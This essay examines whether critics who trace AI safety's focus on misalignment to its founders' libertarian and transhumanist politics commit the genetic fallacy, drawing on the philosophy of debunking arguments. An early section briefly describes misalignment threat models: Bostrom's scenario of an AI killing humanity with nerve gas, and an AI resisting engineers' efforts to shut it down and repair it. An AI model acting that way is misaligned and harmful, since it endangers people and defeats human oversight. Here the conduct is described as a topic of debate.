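# The genetic fallacy objection to political explanations of AI safety's priorities

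## The political explanation and the objection to it

AI safety is the field of research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing harm on a very large scale. It developed mostly outside universities, around a small number of writers, institutes and donors. It has given most of its attention to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend and people lose control of it. It has given much less to power concentration, in which a person, company or state uses an AI that does what it is told to gain control over everyone else.

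Some critics think the founders' politics explain that order. Many of the founders were libertarians, who distrust government and favour free markets, or transhumanists, who hope technology will help people overcome their biological limits. According to the political explanation, these commitments led the field to put misalignment first. Defenders of the field usually reply that the critics commit the genetic fallacy, judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. This reply works against only some forms of the explanation, depending on what exactly the critics are claiming.

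### Two threat models

A threat model describes what could go wrong, by what steps, and who or what would cause it. A much-quoted one for misalignment comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once shared Bostrom's outlook and now attacks it, quotes the passage in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* In the passage, an AI far more capable than people perfects a weapon that copies itself and spreads a microscopic stock of it around the world, too thinly for anyone to detect. At a set time the copies multiply and release nerve gas everywhere at once. The AI in such stories kills people because it can use their bodies as material for its goal, not because it hates them. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by Ozy Brennan, adds that a misaligned AI, unlike an ordinary faulty program, would have reason to stop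 engineers from switching it off and repairing it.

AI systems could help someone concentrate power without malfunctioning. A president, for example, might have systems that can do the work of the army, the police and the tax office, and that reliably carry out every order. Earlier rulers needed soldiers willing to shoot and clerks willing to keep the files, and some coups failed because those people refused. This president could cancel the next election and stay in office without anyone's cooperation. A chief executive with the same systems could do something similar, starting from a business rather than a government.

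The order of priorities is worth arguing about because the two dangers call for different work, which may conflict. Researchers working on misalignment look for ways to give an AI the intended goals and to notice when it has others. Preventing power concentration requires limiting who may give the AI orders. Progress on misalignment could even make power concentration worse, since a perfectly obedient AI is what an aspiring dictator would want.

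### The founders and their politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Singularity Institute, an early organisation devoted to superhuman AI, and in 2009 founded LessWrong, the website around which the "rationalist" community formed. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both had earlier belonged to the Extropian movement, a transhumanist circle that formed around the philosopher Max More in the late 1980s and held much of its discussion on an email list. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a critical history of how transhumanism entered philanthropy, calls the Extropians "decidedly libertarian" and often hostile to the idea of government. A 1995 profile in the Ottawa Citizen listed Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek, both heroes of the free-market right, among the Extropians' sources, along with chaos theory and comic books.

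The movement's creed, *The Extropian Principles*, had an article favouring decentralised and voluntary ways of coordinating society. It was headed "Spontaneous Order", which is Hayek's phrase. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) told the list that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order".

Yudkowsky described a milder libertarianism in an essay for Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. A summary of the essay, *Is That Your True Rejection? by Eliezer Yudkowsky @ Cato Unbound*, attributes his "small-l libertarian tendencies" to government's long record of incompetence, indifference and "outright malevolence".

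The investor Peter Thiel, who gave the Singularity Institute early funding and later helped start OpenAI, stated his politics more starkly in *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009). He opposed "confiscatory taxes, totalitarian collectives" and the belief that everyone must die, and he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. He argued that libertarians should give up trying to win at politics and instead escape it through the internet, outer space or settlements at sea, and that the fate of the world might depend on "a single person" who built the right technology.

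According to Gleiberman, Bostrom was one of several transhumanists who disliked Extropian politics and set up new organisations in the late 1990s partly to get away from it. "Libertarian" therefore describes him poorly, though it fits Thiel well and Yudkowsky with a qualification. Critics who treat "libertarian" and "transhumanist" as interchangeable miss this difference, because "transhumanist" fits all three.

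### Three versions of the explanation

The claim that politics caused the priority can mean at least three things, and different evidence would support each. One source of evidence is dated writings, which show what the founders believed before and after they changed their minds about AI. Another is comparison with groups that have different politics, or the same politics but different views of AI. A third is dissenters inside the field.

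According to the libertarian version of the explanation, the founders worried about state power and overlooked private power. People who think of coercion as something governments do tend to see a dominant company as one that has pleased its customers. They would see a firm that used AI to take over whole industries as a success, and would fear only the AI itself.

There is direct evidence that Max More, a leading Extropian, thought this way about firms. In July 1996 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, objected that free markets drift towards monopoly or oligopoly, and that Microsoft dominated software to everyone's detriment. In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) interpreted "domination" as "great success in the market" and denied the harm. This is a single remark about software companies, made years before anyone had an AI worth monopolising. The exchange also shows that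 someone on the same list held the opposite view.

If the libertarian version is right, we would expect the founders' views about markets to predate their ranking of AI risks, and the ranking to predate the arguments that later supported it. We would also expect left-wing groups that think equally hard about advanced AI to rank corporate power among the top risks. Libertarians who regard superintelligence as a fantasy would still be relaxed about large AI companies. Internal critics of the field's priorities, such as the researcher Richard Ngo, would on the whole be less libertarian than their colleagues.

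Distrust of government should have made the founders quicker than most people to imagine a state seizing power with AI, so the libertarian version can explain only neglect of companies as a threat. If early writers also overlooked dictatorship, some other habit of mind was at work, and Thiel's essay suggests a candidate. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a study of futurist thought, describes a tradition that treats technology as a way out of political conflict. People who expect to leave politics behind have little reason to ask who would use the new machines to rule, whether a president or a chief executive.

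The **transhumanist version** of the explanation traces fear of AI to earlier hopes for it. Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* describes a group of atheists who wanted what religion had once promised, and looked to a superintelligent machine to provide abundance, immortality and a civilisation among the stars. As the machine seemed to come nearer, some of them began to worry that it would turn on its makers. Gleiberman's history describes a similar shift. In 2002 the Singularity Institute was telling donors that few other gifts could do as much good as one that hastened superhuman AI. Later, Yudkowsky's search for a "Friendly AI" gave way to the language of AI safety.

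Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" shows by arithmetic how the hope can produce the fear. He calculated that if humanity is going to settle the surrounding galaxies, getting there one second sooner means more than 10^29 additional lives (a 1 followed by 29 zeros). But a delay prevents only the lives that would have been lived during it, whereas extinction prevents all of them. If the settled future would last a billion years at a constant population, taking one percentage point off the chance of extinction is worth as much as arriving ten million years earlier. Anyone who accepts the premises, including that possible future lives count as much as present ones, should therefore care about safety far more than speed.

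The arithmetic does not single out misalignment. Bostrom's category of existential risk covers extinction and anything else that would "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential, and Brennan gives a dystopia like that of *1984* as an example. A dictatorship that AI made permanent would qualify. Transhumanist hopes can explain why the founders were so afraid of losing the future, but the political explanation also needs to show why they expected to lose it to a machine rather than a tyrant, which those hopes do not explain.

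If the transhumanist version is right, the people alarmed by superintelligence should have been enthusiastic about it first. Transhumanists of the left should become alarmed as readily as libertarians do, and people without transhumanist hopes should seldom become alarmed on their own. Those who give up the hopes should also lose the fear. Torres roughly fits this last prediction, having once found the arguments about misaligned AI "somewhat convincing". But *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković 2026), a committed defence of transhumanism, dismisses much of the alarm about AI as "doomsterism". Ćirković argues that new forms of life do not usually wipe out old ones, since bacteria still exist some two billion years after more complex cells evolved. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also shares the transhumanist hopes and thinks catastrophe very unlikely. These hopes therefore make the fear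 more likely at most, and do not produce it on their own.

The last version, the **comfort version**, is that comfortable people fear only what could reach them. It is about social position more than doctrine. Torres comes close to it in describing the field's picture of the future as the work of "privileged white men at elite universities and within Silicon Valley". *Whose Safety?* (2026) portrays an insular community with overlapping sources of money, and objects that AI companies drew up their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. The comfort version goes further than both by using people's social position to explain which dangers they fear. A well-paid programmer in California will never have to sort descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for as little as $1.32 an hour, as Kenyan workers did to prepare training data for OpenAI, but an AI that killed everyone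 would kill the programmer too.

That may well help to explain why the field paid so little attention to harms that AI already does to poor or marginalised people. It is a weaker explanation for the field's treatment of power concentration, because a dictator can harm the rich too, and property owners have often been among the first to suffer under a new regime. The comfort version therefore has to assume that comfortable people in the field expected to be on the winning side, or at least on good terms with it. With that assumption, it can be tested. If it is right, worry about concentrated power should be greatest among people furthest from the AI companies and their investors, and should rise when members of the field fall out with a company or a government. Prosperous social democrats should rank the risks much as prosperous libertarians do, which the libertarian version would not predict.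 Dissenters should differ from the rest of the field in their background, not in how they vote.

### Why "libertarian" can predict either priority

Someone shown the Extropians' creed and their reading list of Rand and Hayek in 1996 could sensibly have guessed that the AI danger the group would come to fear most was a government with a machine that can plan and police everything. The creed praised decentralisation, and Hayek's best-known argument is that nobody should hold the power to plan a whole society. Yudkowsky distrusts government because of its record of malevolence, and Thiel put totalitarian collectives near the top of his list of enemies.

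The same politics still produces that fear. Daily Friend's *What's the deal with Peter Thiel* (2026) argues for individual freedom and attacks Thiel as a man who set out to escape state power and ended up using it for his own interests. The complaint is about concentrated power, and it comes from someone who still holds the principles Thiel began with.

If the field had put power concentration first, a critic could have explained that by the founders' libertarianism too, and probably more easily. The fact that misalignment came first supports the libertarian explanation only if libertarian founders were more likely to choose that order than founders with other politics. The word "libertarian" alone doesn't settle whether they were. "Libertarians who distrust governments and trust large firms" comes closer, and so does "libertarians who want to be rid of politics". A critic has to choose one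 of these versions before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, they could switch versions whenever a fact didn't fit.

### The TESCREAL argument and its critics

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru gave the fullest statement of this kind of explanation in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that self-improving AI will soon transform the world), cosmism (an even more expansive form of transhumanism), rationalism, effective altruism (the project of doing the most good with evidence and reasoning) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter enormously in ethics).

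Gebru and Torres try to explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to do any task. Jaiswal (2025) summarises their work in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. They trace the bundle's seven movements through transhumanism to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, and find in all of them the same people, mixture of utopia and apocalypse, and preoccupation with IQ. Billionaires sympathetic to the bundle have put tens of billions of dollars into it. On this account, the promise and the dread of AGI are "two sides of the same coin", and talk of safety lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while "centralizing power". A page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded,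 states the same thesis briefly.

The paper is more careful than its reputation suggests. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, and Torres has written in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google are also after profit. But their account is about the race to build AGI, and it explains why misalignment outranks power concentration only as a by-product, if at all. The link to eugenics does little to explain that ranking, whatever it shows about attitudes to race and intelligence. Of the three versions, theirs is closest to the transhumanist one, with some elements of the comfort version.

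Brennan accepts part of the political explanation. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that AI will decide the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Outsiders are right to notice this, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But people can join a conversation without sharing its premises, and Brennan points out that many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Comparing Yudkowsky with Andreessen also weakens the political explanation more than Brennan makes explicit. If they draw opposite conclusions from the same worldview, that worldview cannot be what made Yudkowsky afraid.

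Brennan also argues that the disagreement is really about facts. Someone who thinks AI may drive humanity to extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". But this doesn't answer the critics, who suspect that philosophy and politics had already influenced people's estimates of the risk.

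James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, reply from the left. Their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* shares some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's elite, but accuses Gebru and Torres of reasoning like conspiracy theorists and of ignoring the progressive wing of each of the seven movements. They were still disputing the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The conspiracy charge is overdone, because the overlaps of membership and money are real and can be explained without a secret plan. The point about progressive wings is better, and Hughes is himself an example. Gleiberman reports that in 2002 he urged transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept government action to make new technologies safe and fairly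 shared. Gleiberman reads this as rebranding, but in Gleiberman's own account the turn towards safety came from people who were moving away from libertarianism, which counts against the libertarian version of the political explanation.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics. It traces their talk of secular religion to Christian and ideological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. This history may be right, but an opponent can make the origins of almost any view look embarrassing, and doing so to both sides does not help settle the argument about AI.

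### The genetic fallacy and three separate questions

The standard illustration of the fallacy involves tobacco. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recalls in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA, that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, that its scientists were among the first to link smoking with cancer, and that Hitler gave his own money to an institute researching the dangers of tobacco. When Western countries later considered their own bans, the tobacco industry quickly brought up the precedent. The argument was worthless because the overwhelming evidence that smoking kills does not depend on anyone's politics.

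"Libertarians and transhumanists thought of it, so misaligned AI is not dangerous" is as bad an argument as the tobacco industry's, but few critics argue so bluntly. Torres, in the other Truthdig article, also disputes the danger on its merits. Torres argues that nobody has given a plausible account of how an AI would kill everyone, and that appeals to technology beyond human understanding could support any conclusion. Torres also rejects the argument that a tiny chance of so great a loss is enough, because the same reasoning would justify endless absurd precautions. Brennan answers that people who worry about AI do not rely on tiny chances, because they generally expect very powerful systems well before 2100. This exchange is about the risk itself, so the genetic fallacy has no bearing on it.

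Boudry also thinks that philosophers apply the label too readily. The Nazi origin of smoking bans is irrelevant because the independent evidence against smoking is so strong. When such evidence is weak, the way people came to a belief can be a good reason to hold it less firmly, though it never proves the belief false. How much this applies to the founders' forecasts about machines that did not yet exist is harder to judge than the tobacco case. Boudry also distinguishes whether a story about a belief's origin is true from how much it would undermine the belief if it were. Freud's story that sons murdered their father and turned their guilt into religion would undermine religious belief if it were true, but hardly any scientist believes it.

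Disputes over AI safety's priorities involve three questions: what led people to adopt a priority, whether the claims behind it are true, and how much attention it deserves relative to other problems. In the case of smoking, historians can study whether Hitler's dislike of cigarettes led to the German ban, and medical researchers can study whether smoking causes cancer. A health ministry must still decide how much of its budget to spend on tobacco, given everything else that makes people ill, and a minister who is right about the cancer could get that decision wrong.

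For AI, the historical question is what caused the field to put misalignment first. The second question is whether the claims about risk are true: how likely misalignment and power concentration are, and how bad each would be. The third is how researchers and donors should divide their effort. Politics might have led the field to put misalignment first even if misalignment is the greater danger. The founders might also have reasoned without political bias and still left too few researchers working on power concentration. Brennan compares choosing causes to picking apples, where it is better to take the low fruit from many trees than to strip the tree that has the most. How much one more researcher can add depends partly on neglectedness, which is how little effort a problem receives relative to its size. A problem can be neglected regardless of why people passed it over.

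## When the origin of a belief counts against it

The reason the field put misalignment first is relevant to which danger is greater only if it affected how well the founders judged the dangers. Boudry's suggestion that a belief's origins count when other evidence is weak leaves open how much they count and in which direction. A belief's source may add to its support, remove support or, much more rarely, make the belief less likely to be true.

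### Reliable, unreliable and anti-reliable sources

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, starts with a simple case. If a cat is on a mat, the belief that it is there is true, even if a blow to the head caused the belief.

Someone with perfect eyesight who looks at a mat from a couple of metres away in daylight will almost always be right about whether a cat is on it, so if they believe the cat is there, it probably is. Klement's general form of this argument has three premises: someone believes a claim, the belief came from a particular process, and that process produces far more true beliefs than false ones. It follows that the claim is probably true. People reason from a belief's origin in this way whenever they trust a doctor or a weather forecast.

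Suppose instead that the person shook a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Learning this removes the reason to trust the person, but it doesn't make the cat less likely to be on the mat, because the toy is right half the time. A listener who learns about the eight-ball should go back to what they thought before the person spoke.

The origin of a belief counts against it only if the source is what Klement calls anti-reliable, meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Some teenagers, for example, are determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and someone could arrange mirrors so that a cat under the mat appears to be on top of it. Such sources are rare, though, and Klement concludes that arguments from origins work far more often in support of a belief than against it.

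Klement's exceptions also include an astrologer's very detailed prediction about someone's life. The prediction is almost certainly false, but any detailed guess about a life would be, because a life can go in so many ways. The same applies to detailed stories about AI, such as Bostrom's about nerve gas. A reader who thought the story unlikely before learning who told it should still think it unlikely afterwards, for the same reason.

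To count the founders' politics against the danger of misalignment, critics would therefore have to show that libertarians or transhumanists rank dangers wrongly more often than chance would. The evidence would have to come from past rankings whose outcomes we now know, and neither of the dangers in question has happened yet. Critics can more reasonably hope to show that the founders' ranking is no evidence either way, which matters a good deal to anyone who was relying on it.

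### Appeals to the field's consensus

Many people with a view about AI risk have not worked through the arguments. They defer, meaning they believe something because a person or group believes it, without checking the reasons. There is nothing wrong with this in general. Most of what anyone believes comes from the word of others, as Ballantyne (2015) notes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, and people often reject what they hear by attributing a bias to the speaker.

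Klement's most important exception to the genetic fallacy is about this kind of trust. He first imagines being sure that Athens will host the 2004 Olympics without remembering where the belief came from. He doesn't form such beliefs at random, so the best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper or learned it in some equally dependable way, which means the belief is probably true.

Arguments from expert opinion often have the same structure: the experts believe something, the best explanation is that they have understood the evidence, and so it is probably true. Because that explanation is a claim about what caused the experts' belief, a critic may answer it by proposing a different cause. In Klement's example, someone argues that the story of Jesus must have happened because so many people accepted it for so long. It is fair to reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains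 their belief better. The reply may be historically wrong, and even if it is right, it does not show that the story is false. But it is not a fallacy, because the original argument already depended on a claim about what caused the belief.

A similar reply applies to people who argue from experts' past success instead. Experts may usually be right, but a particular group may still have some feature that makes it an exception. In the same way, a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store will probably buy something, but we shouldn't expect that from his suit if he is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol.

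Suppose a donor asks a researcher why misalignment should come before power concentration, and the researcher answers that nearly everyone who has thought hard about advanced AI puts it first. The researcher is treating the agreement as evidence, which assumes that good arguments produced it. A critic may fairly reply that these people met on the same mailing lists and shared a dislike of government. They now disagree about why the agreement arose, and the researcher can't settle that by accusing the critic of the genetic fallacy.

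If the researcher had instead explained why a capable system with the wrong goal would resist being switched off, the critic's reply would have been irrelevant, like the tobacco industry's remarks about Hitler. But defenders who cite the field's agreement as evidence can't dismiss unflattering causes of that agreement as irrelevant.

### What a debunking argument has to show

A debunking argument tries to show that people should hold a belief less firmly because whatever produced it would have produced it whether or not it was true. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the standard form:

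1. Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it does not respond to whether the claim is true.
3. So the person is not justified in believing the claim.

An easy case is a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would still think so if he did the opposite.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track process leave no room for one that does track the truth. He discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease played a part, it might only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had separate reasons to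 believe. Or it might have led him to look for reasons, and he might have kept the theory because he found good ones. The suggestion undermines Marx's position only if the disease also distorted his search, so that he would have found the reasons convincing however bad they were.

The transhumanist version of the political explanation at first seems similar to the story about Einstein. The founders' hopes for superintelligence explain why they spent years thinking about superintelligent machines when hardly anyone else did, but not what they concluded. Someone who studies a subject out of personal enthusiasm may come to understand it better than anyone else.

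But the field's priority is a ranking, and ranking two dangers well requires examining both. If enthusiasm for the technology led the founders to study misalignment and nothing led them to study power concentration, they could have been right about every step of the argument that misalignment is dangerous and still have had no good grounds for ranking it above power concentration. The libertarian version, if true, would undermine the ranking more, because a founder who could not see a successful company as a threat would have ranked corporate power low even after studying it.

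Kahane points out that debunking a belief does not justify believing the opposite. Both sides of a dispute may also be open to debunking. For example, a socialist who has always seen large firms as the main danger to freedom might well put the risk of corporate control of AI first, whatever the evidence. Kahane also complains that writers in parts of the humanities and social sciences tend to guess at a surprising cause for a belief, treat the guess as established, and then declare the belief discredited.

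Debunking weakens a belief most when the belief has no other support. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude has no bearing on whether the attitude is justified, except that it defeats the argument that the attitude must be justified because everyone has it. Klement makes a similar point about consensus. Kahane thinks debunking can undermine more than Parfit allows, because some beliefs about value rest only on an intuition. Once someone has explained that intuition away, there is no longer any reason to look for another justification.

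Ranking misalignment against power concentration requires judging how much worse it would be for everyone to die than for everyone to live under a permanent dictatorship, and no experiment will settle that. If politics shaped the founders' answer, that is more worrying than if it shaped their claims about how machines behave, which other people can test.

### Upbringing and disagreement

The founders' politics are what philosophers call an irrelevant influence, something that shaped a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. The best-known example is from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean and statements that are true because of how the world is, while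 those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

Everyone's beliefs have causes like this, so such causes can't always discredit a belief. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good evidence could consider themselves lucky that their upbringing had inclined them toward the right view. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, objects that by that reasoning someone could dismiss the news that a hypnotist had planted their belief that Portland is the capital of Maine. Such news is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence rather than about the matter itself. Anyone who received it ought to look up the capital, even though it isn't evidence about which city that is.

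The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that Cohen should be bothered only by the fact that intelligent people at Harvard disagreed with him. White considered a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but would have turned them against the distinction if it had. Cohen would still have cause to worry, and White thought that any plausible account of the worry leads back to disagreement, for instance to the fact that clever professors can make a strong case for a false view. If he is right, the founders' politics are irrelevant to the argument, and critics need only point to well-informed people who put power concentration first.

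Vavova replies that irrelevant influence and disagreement may often occur together but are distinct. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole population, nobody would disagree, but a citizen who discovered the brainwashing would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. Conversely, two people who add the same column of figures and get different totals may disagree only because one of them made a slip. Vavova treats both irrelevant influence and disagreement as evidence of error. On this view, agreement within AI safety does not rebut the political explanation, since shared politics could have produced the agreement.

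Vavova's main example is a volunteer in an experiment who watches a short video and then reads data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people. The data seem overwhelming, and the volunteer buys a puppy for a grandmother who hates animals. The experimenters then email to say that half the volunteers saw a video with hidden images that pushed them towards one reading of the data, and that everyone in that half came to believe what the images suggested. The experimenters can't reveal who was in which half.

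The volunteer can't claim to have been lucky enough to be in the other half on the grounds that pet therapy obviously works, because the email put in doubt whether the data show that it does. The experimenter can dismiss the thought of having been primed too, because that is only a bare possibility, whereas the volunteer has learned that the chance is about fifty per cent.

Vavova draws the Good Independent Reason Principle from this case. Under this principle, people must, as far as they can, adjust their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken about it. The reason must be independent of the belief and of the arguments for it. Being "mistaken" includes being biased or overconfident as well as being wrong.

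The principle requires people to revise a belief only when they have positive evidence of error. They don't have to prove their own reliability first, a requirement White feared would lead to doubt about everything. Cohen regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy. If there is a fact of the matter, one of them was turning out graduates with a false view, so the error could easily be his and he should be less confident. But if he had known that W. V. Quine at Harvard was mesmerising and that A. J. Ayer at Oxford was a bore, he could have suspected that Harvard's students were swayed by Quine's charisma, and so kept his own view.

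A researcher in AI safety who takes this principle seriously has to set aside the arguments about misalignment and ask how likely it is that a small group of friends with unusual politics, most of them hopeful about superintelligence, would rank these two dangers correctly. The researcher can't answer that misalignment really is the greater danger and that the group's politics happened to help it notice, because that relies on the arguments set aside. The researcher may point to the group's record on other questions, or to people with quite different politics who reached the same ranking independently.

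Under the principle, critics also need evidence that libertarians probably overlooked companies. Showing that they might have is not enough, since anyone might have overlooked something.

Some philosophers hold that people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a libertarian and a socialist might rank the dangers of AI differently without either being irrational. Vavova grants that this may be true, but points out that people can still fall short of their own standards, through wishful thinking or poor memory, and can find evidence that they have done so.

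### Suspiciously convenient beliefs

Some influences on belief are worse than which university someone attended. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip imagines a billionaire convinced that income tax is theft and a socialist politician, close to the trade unions, who is sure that the tariffs the unions want do no harm to the world's poor. Both are sincere and have respectable arguments, but their beliefs are still suspicious because they are just what each would like to believe.

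People who hold a convenient belief may be suspected of motivated reasoning, in which a wish to believe something affects how a person gathers and weighs evidence. The person usually doesn't notice this and feels that they are following the arguments. Psychologists have found motivated reasoning across the political spectrum and among educated people. Either it helped to produce the convenient belief, or unbiased reasoning happened to reach the same conclusion. The more convenient beliefs a person holds, the less plausible it is that unbiased reasoning led to all of them.

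Worsnip then argues that a belief's convenience is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it, which in turn is some evidence that the belief is irrational. Since people should become less confident of a belief when they get evidence that it is irrational, Worsnip concludes that they should become less confident of their convenient beliefs, though they need not always abandon them.

This gives Worsnip an answer to White, who compared two disputes with equally divided opinion. Each camp is a random mix of people in the first dispute, while the camps in the second line up with people's backgrounds or interests. White saw no more reason for doubt in the second dispute than in the first. Worsnip replies that the pattern in the second makes it more likely that both sides engaged in motivated reasoning.

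White had also observed that he would not know David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy, and that this is no reason to doubt the date. Worsnip agrees, because studying philosophy does not suggest that someone reasons badly about birth dates.

White admitted that it would be alarming to learn that a coin flip in one's head had settled one's moral opinion, but thought this was because no moral reasoning would have taken place. In Worsnip's version, the coin flip starts a chain of reasoning that always ends in the conclusion the coin picked. That seems just as alarming. So the founders' arguments, however sophisticated, don't rule out that convenience determined their conclusions. Whether those conclusions were in fact convenient for them is a historical question.

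Opponents of Worsnip's view reject the step from "my belief may be irrational" to "I should be less confident of it". They hold that confidence should depend on how well the evidence actually supports the belief. Eyal Tal argues that people should ignore evidence that a belief of theirs is irrational. If the belief is rational, that evidence is misleading. If the belief is irrational, the person should already have given it up, so the further evidence is superfluous.

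Worsnip answers that evidence a perfect reasoner wouldn't need can still be useful to everyone else. An accountant whose totals are wrong should already have corrected them, but learning that she had a fever when she added them up may prompt her to check. This seems right, and it means that Tal's argument fails as a guide for people who make mistakes.

Worsnip also argues that a rule telling people to keep whatever beliefs the evidence supports would in practice let them keep nearly all their beliefs, since motivated reasoning makes the evidence for them look good. That is a reason not to give people this advice, but it's less clearly a reason to think the rule is false. Worsnip links the two with the view, which he admits is controversial, that the truth of a rule about belief depends partly on what people need such rules for.

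A harder objection to answer is that beliefs should fit the evidence, and the billionaire's bank balance is no evidence about whether taxation is just. Worsnip suspects that facts about bias can weaken the evidence a person already has, but leaves defending that idea for another occasion.

For most people who hear about AI risk, though, this dispute hardly matters, because it concerns someone who knows the arguments and has learned that they may have weighed them badly. Someone who defers to the field has only the field's judgment as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the field is. A bias in the field directly weakens their evidence, and Tal's argument does not defend their belief against this.

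In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) takes a position between the two camps. Some beliefs are undermined once their origin is known, such as a philosophical opinion induced by a hypnotist. Others have an irrelevant cause that doesn't undermine them, as when a child learns how litmus paper works in order to win a toy. Some cases fall in between.

In Yarandi's grey case, a historian of medicine, the apolitical daughter of a prominent communist, finds documents showing that the Soviet Union contained an outbreak of plague in the late 1930s. A friend suggests that her upbringing has made her too ready to believe them. The suggestion is worrying and gives the historian a good reason to re-examine the documents, although Yarandi denies that the historian would be at fault if she didn't. It doesn't clearly oblige her to give up the belief.

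Many AI safety researchers are probably in the historian's position, and the sensible response is to recheck the case for putting power concentration first. Worsnip's worry applies here too. Whatever biased the first check can bias the second, so rechecking is worth more when someone with different politics does it.

### How people react to such explanations

*When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, by Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, reports five online experiments on when people treat the origin of a belief as a reason to doubt it. In the first, 173 American adults read about a man called Michael who believes something, for example that there is a God or that germs cause disease. A brain scan shows activity in a certain region while he expresses the belief. Some participants read that activity there usually accompanies true beliefs, some that it usually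 accompanies false ones, and some only that it accompanies beliefs on that topic. Participants then rated how Michael's confidence in the belief should change, from −3 to 3.

The average answer was 1.36 among people who read that the brain region was associated with true beliefs and −0.40 among those who read that it was associated with false ones, much as Klement would recommend. Surprisingly, the group that had read nothing about truth averaged 0.83, so they thought Michael should become more confident because a part of his brain had been active.

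Plunkett and colleagues suspected that these participants had taken the scan as a sign of a healthy brain. In a second experiment, with 107 people, the story stated outright that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true. Participants still thought Michael should become more confident if the region was working "normally" (0.75). If it was working "abnormally", their average answer was close to zero (−0.06). A third experiment, with 258 people, added explanations from genetics, psychology and childhood experience to the ones about the brain, and found the same pattern, though weaker.

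The fourth experiment separated two meanings of "normal". Its 196 participants read that a pattern of brain activity linked to belief in God was either common or rare, and that it came either from a brain system doing what it had evolved to do or from a defect. Whether the pattern was common made no difference. Participants thought Michael should become more confident if the system was working properly (0.39) and less confident if the pattern came from a defect (−0.45). But a brain system can do what it evolved to do and still be bad at finding out whether God exists.

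In the last experiment, 539 people judged a supposed discovery about the causes of belief in God or of atheism. Atheists were more sceptical of the finding when it traced atheism to abnormal rather than normal brain activity. They were more sceptical of the finding about belief in God when it traced that belief to normal activity. Religious participants showed no reliable difference.

None of these experiments looked at beliefs caused by politics, and all the participants were Americans on a single website. The effects were mostly small. In the third and fourth experiments, the researchers excluded about as many people as they kept, mainly for failing reading checks, although the main results held when they included everyone.

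Even so, the experiments give some reason to be wary of how people argue about the founders. Calling a movement a cult, or its members cranks, suggests that something in them has malfunctioned, and readers may lower their confidence without having learned how often such people are right. Calling them visionaries may raise readers' confidence and be just as uninformative. If the atheists in the last experiment are typical, people who already think misalignment is a fantasy will also be too quick to accept an unflattering account of the idea's origin.

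### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic can show how much a political explanation should change someone's mind. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a reader has no idea whether misalignment is a larger risk than power concentration, and so has a credence (degree of belief) of 0.5 that it is. A community of researchers then puts misalignment first. If the community follows the evidence, it will put misalignment first with probability 0.8 when misalignment is the larger risk and 0.2 when it isn't.

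The verdict is four times as likely if misalignment is the larger risk as if it isn't, so the reader's odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1. The reader now has a credence of 0.8, based entirely on deference.

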